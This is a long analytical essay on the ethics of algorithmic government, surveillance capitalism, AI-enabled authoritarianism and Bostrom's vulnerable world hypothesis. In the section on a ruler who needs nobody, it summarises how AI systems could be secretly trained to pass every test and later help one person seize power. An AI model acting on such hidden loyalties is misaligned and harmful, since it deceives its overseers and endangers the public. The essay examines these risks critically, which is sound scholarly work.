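Other philosophers doubt that there is such a right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases, and that a general right would often be unnecessary, unfeasible or badly aimed. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* objects that the explanations people want are difficult or impossible to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcome figures might show an agency that 2% of its refusals are wrong, but a claimant could not learn from them whether her own refusal was wrong.

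Explanations can also help people cheat. A student who knew that the Dutch grant formula counted the distance to the parents' home could report an address that the formula would treat more favourably. Lazar proposes giving sensitive explanations to elected representatives, in private if necessary, as armed forces do. This works for explanations to the community, but it doesn't help Vredenburgh's claimant, who has to know the rules herself to plan.

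### How little voters understand already

In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Bartek Chomanski (2022) disputes the strict claim that a government decision has no legitimacy if people cannot understand it. Chomanski proposes the weaker claim that a lack of understanding is a reason to think legitimacy is reduced. The government then has to justify itself, and it may succeed.

He first uses this claim to support Danaher. He imagines a city whose charter requires a public consultation before any binding decision. The council invites everybody to a meeting in a place reachable only by helicopter. In principle anyone may attend, but the council has clearly not met the requirement. Chomanski thinks a government does something similar if it defends an algorithm as understandable when understanding it takes long and expensive training. The cost is hardest on poor people, who are often the ones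 such programs sort.

Chomanski also argues from how voters actually behave. A single vote hardly ever changes a result, so most people sensibly spend little time studying policy. They have even less reason to study a child-protection model that they never expect to encounter. Ordinary governments also impose decisions on people who don't know how officials reached them. Chomanski therefore suggests that real voters may have "little to lose" from algocracy.

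He supports this with a series of stories about Queen Oona, who judges criminal cases. She is harsher when hungry, has ordinary human biases, and likes to stay in the nobles' favour. A sage begins to advise her. The sage never gives reasons, but independent auditors find that Oona's verdicts become more accurate. They later find that the sage alone is even more accurate, so Oona defers to her whenever the two disagree. Chomanski compares Oona with a queen who has become just as accurate through experience but cannot put her reasons into words. If we would welcome the experienced queen, he argues, we should welcome the one who defers, because neither can explain her verdicts. He also doubts that human judges' stated reasons are reliable guides to their real ones.

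The story depends heavily on the auditors, who can rank the queen and the sage only if they can find out who was guilty. Lazar observes that when a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts rearrest, the judge can never find out what the defendant would have done if released. Patients can reasonably take a drug that works for unknown reasons, because it has been tested in trials and they usually have grounds to trust their doctors. People dealing with a benefits agency often have neither assurance.

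It also matters that Oona is an unelected queen, because her subjects lose no control when she hands her judgment to an unelected sage. A democratic public that has authorised an official to decide does lose control if the official's judgment passes to a system that the public never approved and cannot question.

Voters' ignorance doesn't show that they have little to lose from opaque algorithms. Most people never read a statute, but journalists, opposition politicians and defence lawyers can read it for them, and voters can act on what these people report. This works even when most voters know little, but it fails when nobody outside the system can find out what the system did.

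### Whether opacity is wrong in itself

Mikhail Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only by leading its rulers to violate rights and obligations. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. If so, the usual standards of legitimacy would apply to them with less force, and critics of algocracy (government by algorithm) would need new grounds for their objections.

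Vredenburgh could accept the first half of this, since on her account opacity matters because of the interest it damages. Lazar could not fully accept it, because he holds that people who cannot tell whether their rulers treat them as equals are, for that reason alone, not in a relationship of equals. The disagreement is hard to settle because the two views rarely lead to different conclusions in practice. Testing them would require an opaque government that violated no one's rights, and its citizens could not confirm that they lived under one.

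The second half of Volkov's argument depends on who is ruling. A ministry that buys a program and cuts off payments because of its scores is still a public body, and delegating the work doesn't remove its duties to claimants. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, insist that a person must remain answerable for some decisions however capable the software becomes. Volkov's point would apply to a government with no such person left, which is roughly what Harari fears. But if such a government could owe its subjects nothing, that would be a strong reason not to install it.

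### Which premises survive

The demand that everyone understand the procedures that govern them is too strict, because no large state has ever met it. Chomanski's weaker version is defensible if it specifies who must understand them. People independent of the operator must be able to find out how a system works and report to a public that can act on their findings, and a person facing a serious decision needs enough explanation to respond to it. Danaher's demand for participation is also defensible if it requires only that people have the opportunity to participate, whether or not most of them take it up.

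His claim that algorithms limit participation and comprehension is true of SyRI's risk models, because the state kept them secret, but not of a short published rule like the Dutch student-grant formula. If nobody can work out how a trained model reaches its results, an agency might publish its rules, training data and error rates, name the official responsible, and still be unable to give the woman who lost her benefits a reason she could dispute.

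## The view that the danger is the few who control the systems

Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, defines opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility". On his account, people mostly fail to understand the systems that sort them because someone profits from keeping them ignorant, and a law could change that. The title of his book *The Black Box Society* (2015) refers both to an aircraft's recorder, which logs what happens on board, and to a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Pasquale thinks companies and security agencies now resemble both, because they log what people buy, owe and search for, and hide how they turn the logs into a credit score, a search ranking or a place on a watch list.

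The law helps companies hide how their systems work. A company can claim its scoring formula as a trade secret and bind its staff to silence, while the people it scores have a much weaker claim to keep their own lives private. If an investigator demands records, the company can hand over millions of pages, which makes the relevant ones hard to find. Pasquale also points to the banks that, before the 2008 crash, built securities out of so many layers of mortgages that buyers could not judge what they were buying. Bankers designed these securities and profited from them, whereas Harari and Danaher mostly treat complexity as something that grows by itself.

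Pasquale would let regulators and independent experts inspect the systems in confidence, much as Lazar would show sensitive explanations to elected representatives. He doesn't want companies to publish everything, because some secrets do prevent cheating. "Remediable" may be too hopeful a word for a trained model that its own engineers can't follow. But the model's owner still knows what goal the engineers trained it for, where they set the cut-off, how often it failed in tests and who pays for it. An outsider would most need those facts to hold the owner responsible, and the model's complexity doesn't justify withholding them.

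### Surveillance capitalism

Shoshana Zuboff, a retired professor at Harvard Business School, tries to explain why companies want so much data. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) starts with the by-products of Google's search engine, such as how people phrased a query or what they clicked on, which engineers called "data exhaust". The Nation's *At the Frontiers of Surveillance Capitalism* describes the turning point in her account, a 2003 patent for using such data to target advertisements more precisely. Zuboff calls the data "behavioral surplus" because the company collects more than it needs to run the service.

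Suppose an advertiser pays a dollar per click, and the company shows the advertisement to 1,000 people. If it picks them at random and 1% click, it earns $10. If it uses the surplus data to pick people more likely to click, and 3% do, it earns $30. The company has in effect sold a prediction about those people, who took no part in the sale.

To get from 3% to 4%, the company can learn more about them. Zuboff calls the pressure on firms to collect whatever they can the "extraction imperative". The company can also change what people do, for instance by showing the advertisement at an hour when they tend to give in. A company that sells predictions does best if it can help them come true. Zuboff gives the example of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real towns to catch imaginary creatures. Businesses paid the game's maker to make their premises attractions in the game, and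 the price depended on how many players turned up.

Zuboff thinks the method spread because it worked. In 2008 Sheryl Sandberg left Google for Facebook, where, according to The Nation, she aimed to make money from the intimate information users had handed over. By 2019, when Zuboff published *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, competition for this revenue had extended to people's bodies and cars. Zuboff calls the resulting power "instrumentarian" rather than totalitarian because these companies, unlike a totalitarian party, don't care what people believe as long as they behave as predicted. A review published by LSE (2019) criticizes her for calling surveillance capitalism incomparable to totalitarianism and then repeatedly comparing the two.

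### Is it just monopoly?

Evgeny Morozov, who urged citizens to sabotage such systems, reviewed Zuboff's book at length in *Capitalism's new clothes* (Morozov, 2019). He accepts that companies living off advertising have an incentive to extract ever more data, and that this harms users and democracy. But he objects that she explains only the profits from behavioural surplus, not how digital companies produce value in general. Without that broader account, nobody can tell whether surveillance capitalism is worse than the alternatives. A company that charged a subscription and tracked nobody might still underpay its workers and crush its rivals. If ordinary competition for profit and market share explains why companies gather data, there may be no need to posit a new kind of capitalism.

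The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow makes a related objection in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). He thinks the big technology companies are powerful mainly because they are monopolies that governments allowed to buy up their competitors. A dominant search engine can decide what people find without changing anyone's mind. Doctorow also thinks that Zuboff's claim that these companies can change behaviour comes from the industry's own marketing, and that companies selling advertising have an incentive to exaggerate how well it works. He argues that much of what looks like persuasion is accurate targeting, because someone who sees an advertisement for refrigerators after searching for them already wanted one.

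This second objection seriously weakens Zuboff's argument. A patent shows what a company hoped to do, and an executive's boast to investors shows even less. In the click example, the rise from 1% to 3% involves no influence, since the company found the people who were going to click anyway. Zuboff needs evidence about the rise from 3% to 4%, and she would have to show that it matters outside shopping.

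A company can have a large effect without controlling anybody. If a change to a page raises the share of users who do something from 1% to 1.1%, only one more user in 1,000 does it, but among 100 million users that is 100,000 more people. Whether this matters depends on what they do and on whether somebody else is influencing users in the opposite direction.

The monopoly objection is harder to assess, because monopoly and surveillance support each other. Data helps a dominant company stay dominant, and users who have nowhere else to go put up with worse privacy. But the two theories differ on remedies. Suppose a government split a social network into five companies that all lived off targeted advertising. If monopoly is the whole problem, users should be better off, because they could move to whichever company treated them best, whereas if Zuboff is right, the five would compete to collect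 more data. Both could happen at once, so it would be risky to break up the company without limiting what its successors could collect. Doctorow himself considers surveillance harmful, because companies leak data and states demand it.

Pasquale, Zuboff, Morozov and Doctorow disagree with one another, but they all describe companies that still need customers and staff, and that a determined government could regulate. The catastrophic version of the argument is about people who might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

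### A ruler who needs nobody

Kulveit and colleagues fear that governments will gradually stop needing their people, without planning to. A ruler could also bring this about deliberately, by replacing police, officials, informers and soldiers, who can refuse his orders, with software.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that answer only to him. A coup normally fails if the army won't go along with it, so this would remove the main obstacle. Someone inside an AI company could train its systems to be secretly loyal to one person, so that they pass every test, go into service in government and the armed forces, and later help that person seize power. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, break into computers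 and design weapons that nobody else could match. The last two routes are open to people who hold no public office.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes a similar case in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that autocracies today depend on people to carry out their orders, and that people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He lists four tools that could remove this limit: fully autonomous weapons, AI surveillance, AI propaganda and AI advice on strategy. Armed drones could follow every citizen around. A program that got to know someone over years could slowly shape all of their opinions. An adviser more capable than any statesman could help a ruler combine the other three.

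Amodei imagines a system that reads all electronic communication, perhaps hears most conversations, and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so. The list would contain mistakes, and if traitors are rare, most of the people on it would be loyal, for the same arithmetical reason that a search for rare fraudsters mostly finds honest claimants. A benefits agency ought to worry about such errors, but a dictator may not, at least until they have led him to purge officials he needs.

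Amodei lists democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might misuse the tools. He says the American constitution would probably allow the government to make mass recordings of conversations in public places. Until recently this hardly mattered, because nobody could have gone through the recordings. He would let democracies use AI for defence, except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether. Anthropic has since been in dispute with the Pentagon over such limits.

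Amodei has a commercial interest in the policies he supports. He wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would hold back his Chinese competitors, and he defends selling AI to American intelligence and defence agencies, which are his company's customers. He does put AI companies fourth on his list of dangers, and admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* objects that he treats the commercial race as unavoidable when leaders like him choose to take part in it. That seems a fair criticism of his remedies, but it doesn't refute the argument about dependence, which readers can check without trusting him.

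The argument relies on what Amodei calls "powerful" AI, which would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies. In January 2026 he thought this might be only one or two years away, or considerably further. Less capable systems could still replace many clerks and informers, but would be less likely to replace an army.

### From control to lock-in

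A ruler with such tools could do terrible things for as long as he stayed in power. The economist Bryan Caplan considered whether such a ruler could stay in power indefinitely in a chapter on totalitarianism for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). His answer is hard to reconcile with the view that surveillance is what makes tyranny permanent.

Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* has the telescreen, a television that watches the viewer. Caplan thinks that telescreens would have made it easier for past dictatorships to root out dissent but would hardly have prolonged their rule, because ordinary dissidents were never the main threat. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept the nation in fear by jailing a few thousand people a year. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. The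 Soviet Union and China changed because later leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain the old system. Those who ended it had risen through the party, and telescreens would have shown them behaving impeccably as they rose.

On this view, AI would most help a regime survive if it could detect private doubts among the elite. In 2008 Caplan speculated that brain scans or genetic tests might one day do this. The list Amodei describes, of people who disagree without saying so, would serve the same purpose if anyone could compile it accurately.

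80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists war, resistance and failed succession as the causes that have typically brought down totalitarian states. Defection within the regime and economic failure are also causes, though they often act through the other three. AI would affect these five causes in quite different ways.

Caplan worries most about succession. A regime could avoid the problem by screening candidates, keeping its leader alive much longer, or leaving the state to an AI system that doesn't age. Without such measures, regimes seem to become more moderate over time. In a later Econlib post, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, Caplan argues that stable dictatorships attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who after two generations vastly outnumber the true believers. An AI successor might not become more moderate, but its founder would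 have to get its aims exactly right beforehand, because nobody would be left to correct them.

AI would make the most obvious difference to defection, since a machine that replaces a soldier also replaces a potential mutineer. But people would still maintain the data centres and control the passwords, at least until robots could do the physical work, and each of them would have more power to betray the ruler than any single soldier has today. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, because he cannot easily use people to check it at the same time. Harari's warning about a subordinate whom the dictator cannot check applies here too.

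If several countries have AI, the danger of war remains. Caplan sees foreign countries as the main check on totalitarian rule, partly because they can invade and because party officials who travel can see that people elsewhere live better. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it learns little from others and falls behind. A single world government would have no other countries to fall behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested in a 2006 article that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might let one country subjugate the rest. Caplan answers that modern communications make it very unlikely that the leading country could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough to do this.

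Amodei is less confident, because each generation of AI can help to build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect the countries that fall behind, since AI might find ways to locate their submarines or blind the satellites that detect a launch. The two writers disagree about how quickly rivals can copy an advance, which neither can know. The danger doesn't require a runaway lead, however. Both mention Orwell's world of three tyrannies, in which every state is repressive and officials have no better state to compare their own with.

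Economic failure is less likely to end totalitarian rule than people tend to assume. Caplan notes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. Poverty weakened these regimes mainly because their neighbours were richer. AI could help such regimes in a way Caplan did not discuss. If machines did the research, a closed country might keep up without importing ideas, and then isolating its elite would hold it back much less. But totalitarian states also made disastrous mistakes because people were afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A ruler who trains his AI to please him will have the same problem.

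Closing some of these exits would make a regime last longer, but would fall far short of lock-in. Suppose that succession, defection, war and economic failure each had an independent 1% chance of ending a regime in any year. The regime would have about an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI eliminated three of these risks, it would have the same chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the combined risk would have to stay below about 0.07% a year. The risks need not be constant, and a regime might get better at surviving with practice. Still, anyone who predicts permanent tyranny has to explain how all four risks would fall close to zero and stay there, and the tools Amodei describes directly affect only some of them.

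Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one. Assuming that 25% is the worst case, these figures are consistent only if he sees at least about a one-in-five chance that the number of countries will shrink. He calls the numbers guesswork, and wrote on his Econlib blog (2008) that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously.

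Caplan's figures also show that he worries much more about political unification than about any particular machine. He thinks countries might unite gradually, as trading blocs grow into political unions on the European model. Fear of another disaster, such as biological terrorism or environmental ruin, would make this more likely. He grants that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were otherwise doomed. But he notes that few of the problems people once called intolerable turned out to be so, and that some governments that waged total war on poverty ended up starving their own people.

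## The view that close surveillance may be needed to prevent catastrophe

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers how we might come to face Caplan's choice between doom and a risk of totalitarianism. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks only luck has spared us a black one.

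His main example of that luck is the atom bomb. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard could not have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, a government might have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have guessed why. It might also have confiscated glass, but fragments would have remained everywhere.

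Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
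- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate on global problems when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of black ball.

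| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | A single person or small group can cause mass destruction | Police who intercept every attempt, in every country |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking before a rival does | A global authority that can hold states to an agreement |
| "Worse global warming" | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | A global authority that makes every state enforce limits |
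| "Surprising strangelets" | A physics experiment that everyone thought safe destroys the planet | More caution, if later experimenters are cautious too |

The case for watching everybody depends mainly on the first row of the table. Polluters do their damage slowly, so a state can punish them afterwards. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance might even make wars between states more likely.

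### Why he thinks milder remedies fall short

Halting technological development would mean ending invention nearly everywhere, and Bostrom regards permanent stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. But he wants to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This would delay the danger, but it wouldn't solve the problem if defence remains harder than attack.

Persuading half of the potential attackers to give up would reduce the risk of devastation by much less than half. Suppose that 100 people would use a new weapon, and that devastation means 1.2 billion deaths, or 15% of eight billion. Each attacker would have to kill an average of 12 million people. If a campaign against extremism halved the number of attackers, each would have to kill 24 million. The campaign would therefore prevent devastation only if the weapon killed between 12 and 24 million people per attacker. Nobody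 knows in advance how deadly a weapon will be, and there are about 13 doublings between one million deaths and eight billion. If the death toll is equally likely to fall within any of these doublings, halving the number of attackers prevents devastation about one time in 13. Bostrom puts the reduction in risk at 5% or 10%.

Restricting materials works for plutonium, but would not work for weapons made from glass and batteries. Scientists can keep a discovery secret, but others will make it again. The threat of prison does not deter someone who is willing to die. Bostrom therefore rejects these as general solutions, which leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He thinks some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a country that declined to watch its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it declined because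 its constitution protects privacy.

### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison whose inmates a guard could watch at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the video and sound in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and the objects nearby. If something looks suspicious, the software alerts a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The software blurs intimate body parts, and other people and programs monitor the officers. Encrypting messages would not hide them, because the tag would film the screen. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

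Bostrom says that if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. He doesn't estimate what it would have cost in 2019. At $140 each, monitoring the 7.7 billion people alive then would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which is less than 1% of world output adjusted for price differences between countries and slightly more than 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks that at this price the system would probably pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, which would also give governments a reason to use it for much more than preventing catastrophe.

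Bostrom doesn't recommend building the surveillance system he describes. He says he has given one reason in favour of stronger policing and global governance, and has not weighed it against the opposing reasons. He discussed the idea at TED in April 2019, in *How civilization could destroy itself*. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, a report on the talk in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but he added that a general ability to survive black balls would require it. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

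Bostrom leans further towards building the system when he discusses timing. A reliable system would take years to set up, but the world might have only hours or days of warning if a blogger realised how to misuse a published discovery. We also cannot count on governments to act once they see a danger, since both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war might annihilate them and still achieved only limited disarmament. He therefore raises the possibility of building the system in advance and keeping it on standby.

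### Four objections

Very few people want to kill millions, and those who do also need the skill and the materials. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently easy technology would remove the need for rare skills and materials. One person in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide, and he finds it plausible that the share who could not be deterred is higher. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom's argument holds if such a technology exists, but it isn't evidence that one will. Searching for people this rare would also produce a huge number of false alarms, though Bostrom expects that after losing a few cities the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

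Controls narrower than close surveillance might be enough to prevent catastrophe. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, proposes that researchers map which technologies lead to which others, as strategy games do, and mark the dangerous ones before anyone develops them. Governments could then restrict a few lines of research and leave everyone else alone.

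Bostrom argues that narrower controls in general cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives an example of a danger that a map might miss. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, where the inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark might be able to set the landscape alight, though Nielsen says he hasn't done the detailed calculations. A map that did mark such a danger would also show attackers where to look.

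Narrower controls still seem the better place to start, because they burden only the people who handle pathogens. If the technologies most likely to cause catastrophe come from biology, such controls might remove much of the risk. The remaining disagreement is over how much freedom to give up for protection against dangers nobody can yet identify.

A third objection is that the surveillance system could itself lead to tyranny. Bostrom quotes a warning about compulsory cameras in homes that the police may switch on only with a warrant. Even if the police used them scrupulously for many years, the cameras would still be there when a worse government came to power. He concedes that building "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it. But he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis, and that even a net increase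 in the risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

Whether it is worth accepting depends on the numbers. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, a British website, Bostrom counted permanent lock-in as an existential risk alongside extinction. Suppose that lasting tyranny would be about as bad as devastation. Let *p* be the chance of a black ball that only total surveillance could stop, *e* the chance that the system would in fact stop it, and *t* the amount by which the system raises the chance of lasting tyranny. Even if daily life under the system cost nothing, building it would make sense only if

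*p* × *e* > *t*

If *p* is 10% and *e* is 50%, then *t* must stay below five percentage points. Caplan's guesses imply that uniting the world under one government would raise the chance of lasting totalitarianism by about 25 percentage points. Bostrom's global governance need not be a single state, but if it were, someone who accepted Caplan's guesses and thought the system would work half the time would need *p* to be about 50%. Nobody knows any of these quantities, so the formula can't settle the matter, but it shows that a small chance of a black ball is not enough by itself to justify the system.

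Ćirković adds that *p* may depend on *t*, because totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want destruction. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but if Ćirković is right, an oppressive surveillance system would create more of the people it was meant to catch.

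The fourth objection is that surveillance could have a chilling effect on unusual ideas as well as dissent. Bostrom largely agrees. He says people might become "more guarded and blandly conventional", and that an intolerant majority could impose its views on everybody. He also says that less crime might make people trust one another more, and that his argument supports suppressing only acts that nearly everyone condemns. But the tag would still record everything else. Researchers who avoided odd ideas would also be slower to invent defences.

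### Watching without domination

Nielsen finds Bostrom's remedy extreme, but asks whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning a system with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He notes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet such companies seem to have done individuals relatively little harm. He is also encouraged that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because this leaves obvious improvements to try. The comparison with Apple is less encouraging if the company has done little harm because it can't imprison people.

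The same difference in power weakens David Brin's proposal in *The Transparent Society* (1998) to let citizens watch the watchers. Suppose that a police officer and a street trader can each look up a full recording of the other's day. The officer sees that the trader sold fruit without a licence, and fines her. She sees that he took a two-hour lunch, but she can only complain to his superior, not punish him herself. Danaher's objection to watching from below is that someone still has to make sense of the recordings, and that need also favours the side with more staff and better software.

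Exposure helps when someone with power is willing to act on it. A recording of a police beating can lead to an officer's conviction if a prosecutor brings the case. Exposure helps less when the practice is official policy. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, argues that the more common and serious abuses come from practices that are ostensibly within the rules and that the authorities inflict unequally on poorer and non-white communities. Complete openness would also be dangerous in the situation Bostrom fears, because a public recording of someone building an easily made bomb would show everyone else how to build one.

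In one variation that Bostrom mentions, software would remove identifying details from a suspicious recording and send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities would receive the original only if at least ten of them voted for an investigation.

Structured transparency instead limits what anyone learns in the first place. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define it as enforcing agreed standards about who can know what, when, and what they can do with the knowledge. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. By contrast, a customer who shows a driving licence to prove she is old enough to enter a bar also reveals her name and address.

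Cryptography can let investigators find the records they need without seeing the rest. The FBI caught two bank robbers, known as the High Country Bandits, by comparing the records of phones near the banks they had robbed. According to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?*, the search also caught up 149,999 innocent phone users. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits* (2014), Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum proposed a way to find the phones that appear on every list without showing investigators the others.

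In a toy example, two phone networks each hold a list of the phones near the same robbery, and a phone with the number 5 is on both lists.

1. Network A has a secret key, 3. It raises 5 to the power of 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23, which is 10. It sends the 10 to network B.
2. Network B does the same to the 10 with its own secret key, 7, and gets 14.
3. Network B also scrambles the 5 on its own list, which gives 17, and sends that to network A. Network A applies its key to the 17 and also gets 14.
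4. The two results match, so the phone was near both robberies. Network A knows which of its entries became 14, and gives the police that number.

The order of the keys makes no difference, so a phone on both lists always produces a match. A phone with the number 6 that is only on network A's list ends up as 4, which matches nothing. Real systems use numbers so large that neither network can work backwards from what the other sends. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, report experimental evidence that such methods can yield useful information while protecting innocent people.

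Hiding the lists is only one of five requirements that Trask and colleagues describe. The police must not see the lists (input privacy) or be able to reconstruct them from the answer (output privacy). The police also need to know that the lists are genuine (input verification) and that the networks did the calculation correctly (output verification). There must also be control over who can change the arrangement (flow governance). Even then, the police can copy the number they receive and use it for something else, and Trask and colleagues accept that technology cannot fully solve this problem.

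The method also doesn't restrict what its users search for. The same calculation would find every phone that was present at two opposition meetings, while protecting the privacy of everyone who attended only one. Trask and colleagues say that they address how to enforce a rule about information, not what the rule should be.

Justice William Brennan considered a similar problem in a 1984 US Supreme Court dissent. He imagined a device that could detect whether a person was carrying cocaine, and he thought it mattered whether the police used such techniques randomly or selectively. If they pointed it only at people in one neighbourhood, it would reveal nothing about the innocent but would still be unfair to the guilty. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) argues that searches which reveal only wrongdoing are reasonable only if the authorities conduct them evenhandedly,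 and that the authorities may seize a person only for misconduct serious enough to justify prison.

The question was easy to write for the bank robberies because the police knew when and where they had happened. It would be much harder to write one that finds people preparing an attack of a kind nobody has seen. The software might have to inspect almost everything people do, and its makers would have to guess what to look for. If officials already knew the recipe for the weapon, they could tell the software to search for it, but publishing the search terms would reveal the recipe, so the public could not check what the system was looking for. Bostrom suggests that such a system could require the permission of several independent parties to operate. This safeguard would work only while the parties remained independent, and a ruler who could appoint all of them would control the system alone.

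## The view that the danger is overstated

Harari, Amodei and Bostrom want very different things, but they all assume that the software will work well and give its owner an accurate picture of the country. Sceptics doubt both assumptions, and they doubt that governments will adopt the software quickly. They also think that critics like Danaher compare algorithms with an idealised official who knows exactly why she made a decision and tells the truth about it.

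### Officials are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people often misjudge their own motives and invent reasons afterwards without noticing. A judge's stated reason for jailing a defendant may not be what moved her, and a loan officer who dislikes an unshaven applicant may turn him down and sincerely blame his income. Zerilli and colleagues support some right to an explanation, but they think regulators ask too much when they demand to see inside a model, since nobody demands to see inside a judge's brain. They think an agency should instead offer the kind of short, practical reason that a good official gives. They warn that if the law allows only models simple enough to inspect, it may shut out more accurate ones where accuracy matters most.

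One possible explanation for the double standard is that people object less to human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, attributes this view to Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are mistaken to want it to be more transparent. The second premise looks weak because copies of a program share its mistakes, whereas judges differ from one another. That is a reason to hold the program to a higher standard even if it is no more opaque than a judge. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some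 situations.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. They concede that nobody can tell what an algorithm will do by reading its code. But an investigator can run it as often as she likes to find out, and she cannot test a manager that way.

Suppose a firm hires 30% of the men who apply and 20% of the women. A manager who made the choices will probably deny that sex played any part, and he may believe it. If software made them, an investigator can change one feature of a rejected woman's application and see whether the result changes. She can also examine how the firm built the software. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which produces the screener from past data. The firm had to tell the trainer what to predict. If it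 chose sales revenue, and had always given men the richest sales territories, the investigator has found a likely source of the gap. She may also find that the gap comes from unequal schooling, which the firm didn't cause.

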